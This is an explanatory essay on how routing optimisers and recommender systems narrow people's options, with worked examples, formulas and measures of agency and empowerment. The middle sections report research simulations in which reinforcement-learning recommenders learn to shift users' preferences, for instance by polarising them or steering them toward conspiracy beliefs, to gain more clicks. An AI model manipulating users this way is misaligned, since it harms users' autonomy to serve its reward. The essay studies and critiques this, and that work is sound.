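# Algorithmic optimisation of sequences of action and the loss of human agency

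## What these systems do and what losing agency means

A sequence optimiser computes an ordered series of actions, or the next action in one, to maximise a stated objective. Such systems set the order in which warehouse workers pick items, caseworkers open files and couriers deliver parcels. A courier, for example, arrives at the depot to find her van already loaded, and opens an app that lists the day's stops in order. Some firms let her rearrange the list, while others use an app that doesn't allow it.

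*UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017), written entirely by employees of the American parcel carrier UPS, describes the company's ORION system in unusual detail. It reports that 21 drivers used ORION in 2008 and that UPS expected all 55,000 of its US drivers, each with some 140 to 160 stops a day, to use it by the end of 2016. Drivers' choices were already limited before ORION. From the 1970s, UPS engineers laid down a "base route" through each area, which drivers were supposed to follow roughly. Within it, a driver would look over the first few packages in the van, work out an order in his head, deliver them, and start again. UPS taught its drivers to use their judgement about when to depart from the base route, and ORION took over those decisions.

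### One recommendation and a planned sequence

An app that suggests a restaurant makes a single recommendation, and a person who declines it can still go to any other restaurant. In a sequence of actions, each step changes what the person can do next. *ORBITER* (2026) models couriers' decisions stop by stop. After each delivery, the courier chooses her next order from those she has accepted but not yet served. Her choice changes where she is, what time it is and which orders remain.

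Not every remaining order is a real option, because of deadlines. A person's choice set is the actions or plans she could take at a given moment without breaking a binding limit. In the UPS model, if customer *j* comes directly after customer *i*, the start times must satisfy

$$S_i + t_{ij} + W_j \le S_j$$

where $S$ is the time at which service starts, $t_{ij}$ is the time needed to serve *i* and drive to *j*, and $W_j$ is any wait at *j*. A twenty-minute detour at the fifth stop therefore pushes back every later start time, unless the plan contains some waiting to absorb it, and a parcel promised by noon may drop out of reach. The van adds a constraint of its own. Staff load it in roughly the planned order, so a courier who departs from the plan also spends longer looking for parcels.

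ORION has the same parts as most sequence optimisers. Its objective is to minimise the sum of travel cost, paid waiting, penalties for lateness, and penalties for moving a customer too far from its usual place in the route. UPS also penalised left turns and zigzagging across busy streets more heavily, for safety. Anything left out of the sum, such as a driver's wish to finish near home, has no weight. The constraints require the driver to visit every customer once and to visit some groups of stops in a strict order.

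The system then predicts driving and service times. UPS found commercial maps too imprecise for this and corrected them with satellite positioning data from its own vans. Next, the software searches for a route, but it cannot check every possibility, because 57 stops can be ordered in about 4 × 10<sup>76</sup> ways. *Inside the Increasingly Complex Algorithms That Get Packages to Your Door* (MIT Technology Review, 2017) reports that the British grocer Ocado's software starts from a random allocation of deliveries to vans, tries four million changes a second and keeps the best results. An "optimised" route is the best one found in the time available. Holland and colleagues concede that ORION misses things a person would easily notice.

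Finally, the plan has to reach someone, through a screen or a target. Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* reports that during ORION's rollout, route planners could see a map and estimated arrival times, while drivers on the road saw only the order of deliveries, though kiosks at the depot showed them more. A driver who sees only the order can follow it or depart from it, but has little information for judging it. Newer products may also give explanations to the office first. FreightWaves' *How HERE boosts AI route optimization with a reasoning layer*, a vendor interview from July 2026, describes a prototype that would give dispatchers the reasons behind a route.

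### Operators, decision subjects and their errors

The operator is the person who receives the system's output and acts on it or reviews it. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, such as a defendant, patient or claimant. When a judge reads a defendant's risk score, the judge is the operator and the defendant is the decision subject. Their interests can diverge, because a rule that leaves the judge freer to ignore the score may help or hurt the defendant. One person can also be both. The courier is the operator of the routing app, but once a manager reviews a score of how closely she followed the app, she is the decision subject and the manager is the operator.

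A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, and a human on the loop if it acts unless a person supervising it intervenes. Both terms describe who can stop a decision, but neither guarantees that this person is paying attention. Neither term fits the courier well, because she carries out the plan and nobody asks her to approve it.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary information, even when that information is correct. It can lead to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, as when a driver follows an app the wrong way down a one-way street. It can also lead to omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem that the automation did not flag, as when a driver misses a parcel because the app did not list it. Laboratory experiments have measured how common these errors are. The opposite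 tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

These tendencies make the override rate (the share of automated recommendations that operators reject or change) hard to interpret by itself. A low rate may result from good advice or automation bias, and a high rate from bad advice or aversion. Telling these causes apart requires knowing which recommendations were right.

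### Three ways to lose agency

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, use "practical agency" to mean making decisions, forming plans and carrying them out. They hold that a person's agency is of good quality only if she has, among other things, an adequate range of options and the means to act on them. Agency here has a narrower meaning taken from that account: having several worthwhile options and being able to act on them. Because the options must be worthwhile, a courier who may swap the order of two neighbouring houses gains almost no agency. Formal measures such as empowerment, which is counted in bits, are attempts to quantify what a person's actions can still change.

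On this definition, a person can lose agency in three ways. The simplest is that someone removes the options. Upper's *How driver app sequence flexibility works*, a help page from a routing vendor, explains that drivers can take a stop out of turn or reverse the route, but only if the employer's settings permit it. Patel's *How to manually change the stop order in driver app*, apparently an older page from the same vendor, says that drivers cannot change the order in the app at all, because the dispatcher has already optimised the route.

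A system can also leave an option open but make it harder or riskier to take. Samsara's *Out of Sequence Arrival Notifications* explains that when a driver reaches a stop out of order, the app displays a pop-up and gives her one minute to confirm or decline the arrival. If she confirms, the app asks for a comment explaining the change and logs her comment. This is a small burden unless managers use the log against her. *Meet ORION* (2014), by TDU, a reform group within the drivers' union, claimed that UPS drivers could leave the computed order, but that managers called in those who followed it less than 85 per cent of the time or drove more miles than projected. TDU was campaigning against the system, so this is one side's account of how managers behaved.

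The third way people lose agency is that they stop using options that remain open and easy to use. Dispatch's *Why is my route locked* describes a route that any driver can unlock with a tap. Drivers who rarely do so may have lost nothing, because they may have looked at the route and found it good. But they have lost agency if they no longer look, or could no longer work out a better order themselves, even though they can still unlock the route. This loss is the hardest of the three to detect, because the records are the same whether drivers are content with the route or dependent on it.

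Optimisation alone does not take away workers' agency. Vice's *Amazon's cost saving routing algorithm makes drivers walk into traffic* reported in 2021 that Amazon's contracted drivers had to follow the app's directions, while its gig drivers could change the order of their stops. Amazon Flex's *How to adjust your delivery route for increased flexibility* confirms that gig drivers may regroup their stops, though they must still deliver every package. *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (2026) describes a delivery firm with more than 2,000 delivery centres that allocates the parcels but lets its couriers choose the order and the route. Samsara's *Dynamic Route Reordering for Fleet Operations* describes a setting that employers can use to let drivers rearrange stops without a dispatcher's approval.

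An employer who can switch such a setting on can presumably switch it off. Rubel and colleagues would say this power makes the driver less free even if the employer never uses it. Their example is a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission. She is unfree even if he gives it and nobody interferes with her. Counting the options a driver has today does not reveal this kind of dependence.

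Postal workers in Canada have bargained over who sets their routes. Canada Post's *Understanding our new global offers* proposed "dynamic routing", under which letter carriers would bid on an area and a work schedule, and the corporation would optimise the routes within that area based on each day's deliveries. The World Socialist Web Site (2024), a partisan outlet, objected that carriers would lose the routes they "own" and any idea of what next month's work would look like. This is a longer-term loss than losing control over the order of a day's stops. FreightWaves' *Canada Post, letter carriers hammer out details on final contract* reports that, according to the union, the eventual agreement leaves out dynamic routing. Canada Post (2026) announced on 1 June that members had voted to accept the agreements, which run to the end of January 2029.

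### What people gain by handing over the choice

The case for these systems is substantial. UPS put the cost of ORION at 295 million dollars and its savings by December 2015 at 320 million. At full deployment it expected to save 300 to 400 million dollars and 100 million miles of driving a year, or about seven miles per driver per working day. These are the company's own figures, though a finance unit outside the project checked them. Not all the savings come from taking the choice of stop order away from drivers, because UPS also corrected its maps, retrained staff and updated its time studies as it deployed the software.

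Holland and colleagues write that ORION also benefits drivers by sparing them from working out a complicated order under time pressure, and that some feel safer because they can concentrate on the road. They add that a small percentage of drivers and managers still disliked it, and that some drivers could do better than the software. No driver could have compared 10<sup>76</sup> orders, so much of what the software took over was a choice nobody could fully make. Rubel and colleagues regard shortfalls in freedom as usually bad, but accept that more choice is not always better and can bring anxiety instead of satisfaction. A person arguably uses her agency when she hands over a tedious decision, knows what she is handing over and can take it back. Whether couriers are in that position depends on the settings, logs and targets that accompany the plan.

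### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry that automation weakens the people it leaves in charge long predates delivery apps. Bainbridge (1983) set it out in *Ironies of Automation*, which is mostly about process plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers who think the operator is unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the machinery and takes over when it fails.

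Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and skill fades without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a novice, at a moment when something has gone wrong and the task is harder than usual. He also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this. Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The computer also weighs more factors, and does so faster, than the person checking it. If the firm installed it because human judgement was not good enough, that person has no good basis for deciding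 which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The most reliable systems, which need intervention least often, may therefore need the most spending on operator training.

Bainbridge wrote that an operator who follows advice reacts more slowly and in a less integrated way than one who can generate the sequence of activity himself. Following advice also gives him no practice in thinking the problem through. In delivery, unlike in the plants she wrote about, plans fail all the time. The HERE executive in the FreightWaves interview says a perfect plan at six in the morning can be out of date by nine. Jack Levis of UPS, in an undated interview with the mapping company Esri, said that ORION's order never changed once a driver had left the building, so a driver who met a closed road had to replan and kept in practice. He said UPS's next version would update during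 the day and supply the next move. By Bainbridge's reasoning, that version would take over the ordinary replanning too and leave drivers only the cases in which the update was wrong.

It is uncertain how far her argument applies here. The argument draws on other people's studies of plant operators and pilots, and it gives no rate at which any skill decays. She was not against computer assistance, and she cites a simulator study in which an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit, although manual control gave better results on a simple task. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes her idea further and treats the variability of human performance as an asset, without which procedures and automation would seldom work. UPS's experience with ORION gives this some support. The first version produced routes that drivers could not use, partly because it ignored established habits such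 as serving businesses early in the day. The routes became usable after the team built the old base route into the model.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use a formal model to prove what follows from its assumptions, such as how many plans still meet every deadline once the spare time is used up, but not to show that people value the plans that are no longer possible. Conceptual and legal standards set out what human control should ensure and who is accountable for a decision, but evidence is needed to show whether anyone meets them. Laboratory experiments provide the best evidence on cause because the experimenter knows which advice is wrong and can randomly assign who receives it. However, the tasks are usually short, and mistakes have few consequences for the participants.

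Field data come from real work with real consequences, but they can omit the alternatives a worker had. *ORBITER* points out that a courier's recorded trajectory contains the route she took but not the outstanding orders from which she chose each stop. Even when the data show a clear pattern, they don't establish its cause. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) finds that Amazon drivers' routes differ systematically from the shortest-time tours because drivers tend to finish one zone before starting the next. They could do this because of local knowledge, habit, or the way the van was loaded.

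Usage logs record what people accepted, edited or rejected, often in very large numbers, but an approval given after careful thought can look identical to one given without any. Accident reports give the most detail about a single case, sometimes minute by minute, and can establish that a supervising person had no realistic chance to intervene. They cannot show how often such failures occur, because investigators start them only after something has gone wrong and the reports omit the days when people relied on the same system in the same way without incident.

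## How optimising a sequence of actions removes options

Suppose a courier has four stops, at 1, 2, 3 and 4 km along a straight road from the depot, and does not need to drive back. She can visit them in 24 orders. The shortest route, straight out along the road, is 4 km. The longest routes are 10 km. For example, if she visits the stops in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, she drives 3, then 2, then 3, then 2 km.

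Her employer now limits the distance. Slack is the spare distance or time between the best plan and the limit, so a 6 km limit gives her 2 km of slack.

| Limit | Slack | Orders within the limit | Possible first stops | Orders that finish at stop 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 6 km | 24 | 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 6 |
| 7 km | 3 km | 12 | 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 4 |
| 6 km | 2 km | 6 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| 5 km | 1 km | 2 | 1 | 0 |
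| 4 km | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |

By cutting the route limit from 10 km to 6 km, a manager removes 18 of the courier's 24 possible orders without telling her which one to take, and can still say that drivers choose their own routes. The 6 km limit sounds more generous than it is, because it is 50% longer than the shortest route but leaves only a quarter of the orders.

The number of orders is a crude measure of what she has lost. Suppose she lives next to stop 1 and would like to finish there. Lowering the limit from 10 km to 7 km takes away almost nothing she wants, because the only orders ending at stop 1 that it removes are two 9 km zigzags. Lowering it again to 6 km removes all the remaining orders that end there. On a real route, even a tight limit may leave a huge number of orders, but many of them will differ only trivially. This is one reason researchers have proposed measures such as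 empowerment instead of simply counting options.

An employer can set the limit without stating it as a distance. If TDU is right that UPS managers called in drivers who exceeded their projected mileage, and the projection was the length of the computed route, those drivers could not take any longer route without risking being called in.

### Showing one order, and using up slack early

A courier can also lose options that still meet the distance limit, because she never sees them. With a limit of 7 km, she could visit her four stops in twelve different orders, but an app that lists the stops as 1, 2, 3, 4 shows her only one. She can work out the other eleven in her head for four stops, but not for a full round. Telling the software what she wants may not help much. If she could ask for a route that ends at stop 1, it would find four that tie at 7 km and normally display only one, though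 she might prefer another, for example because a shop opens late.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use a formula that makes the effect of display explicit. They model people who pick from a list of recommended items, and assume that the chance of picking item $x$ is

$$P(x) \propto (\text{share of the list that is } x) \times e^{\beta v(x)}$$

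where $v(x)$ is how much the person values the item and $\beta$ is how consistently she follows her preferences. An item that is missing from the list has a zero in the first term, so she never picks it, however much she would have liked it. This suits a media feed better than a delivery round. The courier can see the road and knows her parcels, so for her a one-line display makes the alternatives harder to find without ruling them out.

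Earlier steps also restrict later ones. If the courier goes to stop 1 first, she can visit the remaining stops in any of five orders and stay within the 6 km limit. If she goes to stop 2 first, she has to go back to stop 1 and then out to 3 and 4, because returning to stop 1 uses up all her spare distance. If an app gives her one stop at a time, she may agree to the first without knowing that it has fixed the order of the rest.

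The shortest route in this example begins at stop 1, which happens to keep the most orders open. An objective that counts only distance does not measure how many options remain, so the optimiser will choose the shortest route even when its first step leaves few of them. Some objectives, including ORION's, even penalise waiting time, although it is part of a driver's slack.

### Advice that changes what people want

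So far the courier's preferences have stayed the same and only her options have changed. A system that learns from people's behaviour can add a feedback loop in which its advice changes what they want, they act differently, and the system learns from the new behaviour. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) built a set of small simulations of this loop to support their argument that doing what people intend isn't enough to make an AI system safe, because the system can reshape their intentions.

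In the simplest model, a person has four possible actions, each with an expected reward of 1. A learner estimates the reward of each action by temporal-difference learning, moving that action's estimate part of the way towards each reward it observes. The learner ranked each action best for the following share of 10,000 steps.

| Reward | Chance of receiving it | Share of time ranked best |
|---|---|---|
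| 1 | 100% | 23% |
| 4 | 25% | 28% |
| 10 | 10% | 31% |
| 100 | 1% | 18% |

No action is better than the others on average, so the ranking at any moment mostly reflects recent luck. The top-ranked action keeps changing, and none ranks first for even a third of the time. A learner that only observes therefore leaves the person's options roughly unchanged.

Mitelut and colleagues then let the advice change the person's values. Each time the learner recommends an action, the value of that action to the person rises by 1/200 of the size of the random drift in values. One action then comes to dominate the others, even if it was no better to begin with.

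A rough calculation shows why so small a push can matter. Suppose an action's value drifts up or down by about one unit per step. These changes partly cancel, so after $n$ steps the value is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ units from where it started. A push of 1/200 of a unit always goes in the same direction, so if the system recommends the action at every step, the pushes add up to $n/200$ units. After 100 steps, the drift is about 10 units and the total push is half a unit. After 40,000 steps, both are about 200 units, and from then on the total push is larger than the typical drift.

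### What the collapse depends on

The same calculation shows that the result is fragile. Suppose that at every step the value also moves 1 per cent of the way back to where it started, because the person gets bored, takes advice from someone else or remembers what she used to like. The push then raises the value by only half a unit in the long run, while the random drift still spreads it by about seven units in either direction, so what ranks first would keep changing much as before. A small influence on the person therefore leads to the collapse only if nothing undoes it.

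Mitelut and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that people lack biological and psychological mechanisms to protect them from losing agency. But the assumption is built into the simulation, so the simulation can't test it. The simulation also rules out correction by experience. Its four actions are equally good on average, so the person never finds out that she has settled on a bad one, whereas a courier who follows a bad route hears about it from customers the same day.

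The other assumption is that advice makes an option more attractive. It may sometimes make the option less attractive, because of algorithm aversion or because people tire of things they see too often. If each recommendation slightly lowered the value a person placed on the recommended action, whichever action she valued most would tend to lose that position, and she would end up with more variety than without advice.

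It is also unclear how much she loses when she comes to choose only one action. Her expected reward is unchanged. But if she settles on the fourth action, she gets nothing 99 times out of 100, which is very different from a certain reward of 1, and she no longer switches between the two. Whether that is a harm depends on whether one values being able to change one's mind for its own sake or only for the better results it brings.

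Mitelut and colleagues had in mind superhuman systems, which could influence people far more effectively than today's tools. Their simulations are best read as showing that advice can narrow a person's choices even when there is no intent to deceive and no option is better than the rest. They don't measure how often this happens to users of a routing app or a chatbot.

### Recommenders that gain from changed preferences

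The learner in that model does not plan ahead, and the narrowing is a by-product. Software trained by reinforcement learning to maximise reward over a whole sequence of recommendations raises a different worry. This training favours early steps that bring little reward themselves but increase the reward from later ones. If changing the user has that effect, the software can learn to do it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a simulation in which this happens. A recommender shows each user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on any other. The recommender is not given these probabilities. Based on field research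 into polarisation, Kasirzadeh and Evans added a rule that showing partisan users articles from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a maximum chance of 75 per cent.

The policy that the software learned for left-wing users had three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked on but which pushed her further to the left. For the second half, it showed left-wing articles, which she clicked on. It did the reverse for right-wing users. For centrists, on whom the rule had no effect, it recommended what they already liked. The same phases appeared with partisan users who were not included in training.

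Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this with a crude alternative that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It received about as much reward. They find this alarming, because the software kept converging on the polarising policy even though a less harmful one would have achieved a similar reward. A designer who ruled out the polarising policy would therefore have given up very little reward. They describe their setting as highly abstracted. They also wrote in the polarising effect by hand, so the experiment shows that such software can find and use the effect where it exists, but does not measure how strong the effect is in real users.

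Carroll and colleagues make a similar assumption in a different way in their 2022 simulation. Their simulated users drift towards "convenient" preferences, which the feed is likely to satisfy. In some parts of the preference scale, users also choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. A recommender trained to plan ahead drove users who started with similar preferences to one spot on the scale. A recommender that maximised only the next response pushed them the same way but less strongly. With random recommendations, users stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which the planning recommender would act on its incentive to shift users' preferences, and that real users may behave differently.

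Making a recommender short-sighted is not a reliable fix. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which showing conspiracy theories to a man called Bob loses the system 100 points at first, because he dislikes them, but earns it 100 points each time once he believes them. Influencing him is worthwhile only if the system plans at least three steps ahead. But clickbait wins the next click and loses the user's trust, so a short-sighted system will use it, while one that plans further ahead will avoid it. Deployed systems may be hard to classify as short- or long-sighted. According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Netflix's recommender optimises for immediate signals such as plays and thumbs, but uses them as proxies for whether members will stay in the long term.

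### Fixed values, limits and an agency term

Fixing a system's view of a person's values at the outset stops it from following preferences it has itself changed, but its advice can still change her preferences. Mitelut and colleagues include a variant in which the recommender works from such a fixed view and so gets no reward for changing her. If the fixed view ranks one action first, the recommender suggests that action at every step, and if each recommendation makes the action slightly more attractive to her, she ends up attached to it.

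Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route in their 2024 paper, and call the result "lock-in". In one of their examples, a therapy chatbot is trained on the preferences of a user, Charlie, at a time when he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining the system periodically may not help, because a locked-in person may state the same preference again. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one even though he is miserable.

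Mitelut and colleagues' other variant puts a hard limit on how far the system may influence the person's values. In the rough calculation above, the push stops growing once it reaches the limit, while the random drift continues and can still reorder the actions. Choosing the limit is difficult. Carroll and colleagues examined the strictest case, in which the system must leave the person's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without it. In most of their examples, the only policy that met this requirement was to do nothing. A strict limit also rules out influence that people want, as when they use a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot in order to change.

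Another option is to penalise influence instead of forbidding it. Carroll and colleagues (2022) tried this by rewarding the recommender partly for items that suited the user's initial preferences and partly for items that suited the preferences she would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Fit with initial preferences | Fit with preferences under random recommendations |
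|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty worked as intended. Engagement was about 30 per cent lower than with the planning recommender without a penalty, a loss that a company would surely notice, although Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight. It was only about 8 per cent lower than with the short-sighted recommender. These figures come from training directly on the simulated users. Training on a learned model of those users, which is closer to what a real company could do, gave a similar improvement.

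Mitelut and colleagues favour a broader remedy, which is to make the person's future agency a separate part of what the system optimises. One simple way to write the idea is

$$\text{score}(a) = U(a) + \lambda A(a)$$

where $U(a)$ is how well recommendation $a$ serves what the person now intends, $A(a)$ is an estimate of how much agency she will have afterwards, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to it. In their four-action model $U$ is the same for every action at the start, so even a tiny $\lambda$ would be enough to favour whichever recommendation leaves her most open to the others. In most real cases the two terms will conflict and someone has to choose the weight. The peer-reviewed version of their paper, *Position* (2024), is more cautious than the original and says that agency "may need to be separated and explicitly optimized for".

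They also argue that AI systems, rather than people, must increasingly estimate $A$. This follows from their premise, since a person whose intentions have been reshaped is a poor judge of what she has lost. But she then relies on the system to decide how much freedom she needs, which looks much like the dependence on permission that Rubel and colleagues object to.

No single formula seems likely to settle the matter. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper compares eight objectives, including the fixed view and the strict limit, and finds that each either encourages influence people would not want or is so cautious that it often recommends doing nothing. One objective allows an action only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would prefer it to having no system at all. Bob's preferences before and after he comes to believe in conspiracies conflict so completely that only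 leaving him alone passes this test. Carroll and colleagues are still fairly hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

### Tests on deployed platforms

Evidence from real platforms is more limited than the theory, and mostly concerns media feeds. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* gives the sample as 4,965. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used the platform more and moved towards more conservative political opinions. They also followed more conservative activist accounts, which the algorithm promoted.

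Nature Asia (2026) reports that switching the algorithm off had little effect on views or following behaviour. People kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithmic feed. This is a case of an early step shaping later ones, and it is some evidence, at least over seven weeks, for the assumption that nothing pulls people back. It may also explain why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found little effect from switching the algorithm off. Scimex notes that those experiments could not show whether the algorithm had influenced users before the experiments began.

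The result gives less support to a collapse. The experiment found no significant change in self-reported partisanship or in hostility between political camps, and it measured which way opinions moved, not whether each person's range of interests narrowed. The shift could come entirely from what the algorithm promoted, without the algorithm learning from users' changed behaviour. X's algorithm may also have changed since 2023.

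*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) comes closer to testing the feedback loop. In a large randomised experiment, a platform ran a temporary content-moderation campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign changed what users did, and the recommender learned from the new behaviour and changed the mix of content categories in their feeds. Engagement stayed different after the campaign ended, and the platform unintentionally became more engaging. The authors cite the changes in the feeds and differences between users as evidence that these effects came from the recommender's learning and not simply from the campaign's persuasiveness or novelty.

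This is good evidence that a deployed system can turn a brief change in behaviour into a lasting one, but it doesn't show whether the users' choices became narrower. The paper suggests that platforms could use such campaigns deliberately, to discover tastes the recommender had missed and match people with content they like better. The same loop could therefore add options for a user whose feed had been stuck on one subject.

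## Ways to measure the choices a person has left

The simplest way to measure how much choice a courier has lost is to count her options before and after a change. In the four-stop example, she went from 24 possible ways to order her stops to six when her employer cut the limit to 6 km. Options can be counted without knowing what she wants, but the count then treats them all as equally valuable. By this measure, a person with ten miserable jobs to choose from has more choice than a person with two good ones, though few people would prefer the ten.

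Economists and philosophers discuss this problem under the name "freedom of choice". Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that counting is harder to avoid than it looks. They made three assumptions:

- Any single option, on its own, offers as much freedom as any other.
- Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which set offers more freedom.

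Anyone who accepts all three has to rank sets by the number of options in them. Suppose Ana can take route 1 or 2, and Ben can take route 3 or 4. Route 1 alone offers as much freedom as route 3 alone, so if we add route 2 to each, routes 1 and 2 offer as much as routes 2 and 3. Likewise, route 2 alone offers as much as route 4 alone, so if we add route 3 to each, routes 2 and 3 offer as much as routes 3 and 4. Ana and Ben are therefore equally free, even if both of Ben's routes are dreadful.

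The assumption about adding an option is probably the easiest to reject. A commuter who already has a red car gains very little from a blue one, while a commuter who could otherwise only take the train gains a lot. But rejecting the assumption for this reason requires a way to judge how different two options are.

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected that nobody can judge how free a person is without asking how much she values her options. Economists usually go further and judge a set only by its best option, as Ferreira and colleagues explain in *Freedom counts*. On that view, the two good jobs beat the ten bad ones, but an extra option is worth nothing unless it is better than all the others. This misses the difference between a starving man and a fasting man, another of Sen's examples, which Silva-Leander recounts in *Measuring Freedom*. Both men go without food, but the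 fasting man could eat. If he most wants to fast, the option to eat doesn't improve his best option, yet it makes an obvious difference to his situation. Sen's 1987 lecture *Freedom of Choice* therefore separates the intrinsic value of freedom from its usefulness in getting other things.

Ferreira and colleagues asked people in several countries to rank sets of options. A large majority ranked the sets by the number of options when asked which offered more freedom, but people used various rules when asked which would leave someone better off. Counting options may therefore closely match what most people mean by freedom but still be a poor guide to what is good for them.

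A measure that satisfies every intuition may be impossible. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* lists five plausible conditions and argues that they can't all hold. One is that adding an option never makes a person's freedom less valuable. Another is that adding an option everyone must like less than the existing ones never makes it more valuable. Delivery routes raise a similar difficulty. If sensible couriers would disagree about which of two routes is better, having both seems to be worth something, and adding a third that everyone prefers shouldn't reduce that value. But a courier who starts with only the third route seems to gain nothing from being given the other two, which nobody would pick.

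### Empowerment and effective empowerment

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), who build artificial agents, wanted a general measure of how much control an animal, person or robot has over what happens to it. They rejected counting actions because two actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results on different occasions. For example, turning a page with the left hand instead of the right makes no difference to someone who cares only about which page is open.

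Their solution comes from information theory. They treat a person's actions as a message that she sends into the world, and what she observes later as the message received. If $A$ is her action and $S$ is the later state, the mutual information between them is

$$I(A;S)=\sum_{a,s} p(a)\,p(s\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{p(s)}$$

This is the average number of bits that the later state reveals about which action she took. It depends on $p(a)$, which is how often she takes each action. Empowerment is the largest value she could reach by changing how often she takes each one:

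$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity. $A$ can also stand for a whole sequence of actions, such as a delivery route. Klyubin and colleagues count only the results that the agent can perceive, while later researchers often use the state of the environment.

If a courier has four options that lead to four different results, her empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If two of the four lead to the same result, it is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. If the result is the same whatever she does, it is zero. Unreliable options lower her empowerment. Suppose she has two options, and each produces its own result nine times out of ten and the other's result otherwise. Her empowerment is then about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

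Empowerment concerns what a person could do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that the pattern of actions that gives the maximum may not match how anyone actually behaves. Effective empowerment uses the person's actual $p(a)$ instead of the one that gives the maximum. Suppose an operator has four distinct options but always accepts the one that the system recommends. She has 2 bits of empowerment because all four options are open, but 0 bits of effective empowerment because her action never varies, so the result provides no information about it. If she accepted the recommendation 90 per cent of the time and divided the rest evenly among the other three options, her effective empowerment would be about 0.63 bits.

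The analyst has to calculate the figure separately for each recommendation, or it can easily come out too high. Suppose the system recommends each of the four options equally often and the operator always accepts. Her actions vary from case to case, so a calculation that ignores the recommendations would give the full 2 bits, although the software decided everything. Calculating separately for each recommendation again gives zero.

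A low figure doesn't show that anything is wrong either. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, point out that someone who pursues a single goal in a fixed way also scores zero, because her actions don't vary. An experienced courier who always takes the route she knows is best would get the same score as one who no longer thinks about her route, while an operator who chose by rolling a four-sided die would get the maximum.

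### Measuring goals instead of influence

Empowerment accounts for duplicate options but not for bad ones. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how serious this problem can be with an example simple enough to check by hand. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and an assistant chooses between two interfaces.

One interface gives a user seven switches that have nothing to do with her four goals. At each step she can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives her eight possible moves. Over three steps, her empowerment is $3\log_2 8 = 9$ bits. The other interface lets her reach one of her four goals at one of the three steps, or none. That makes 13 possible histories, so her empowerment is $\log_2 13$, or about 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would give her the switches and leave her unable to reach any of her goals. A delivery app that let couriers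 change dozens of display settings but not the order of their stops would have the same defect.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore measure power by the goals a person could attain. For each possible goal $g$, they estimate her capability $C(g)$, which is the probability that she would attain the goal if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. Her individual power is

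$$I=\log_2\sum_{g} C(g)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) is greater than 1, and the suggested value is 2. With that exponent and no discount for delay, a person who can attain any of four goals with certainty has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of power. If two of the four are certain and the other two each have probability 0.5, the sum is $1+1+0.25+0.25=2.5$, and her power is $\log_2 2.5$, or about 1.32 bits.

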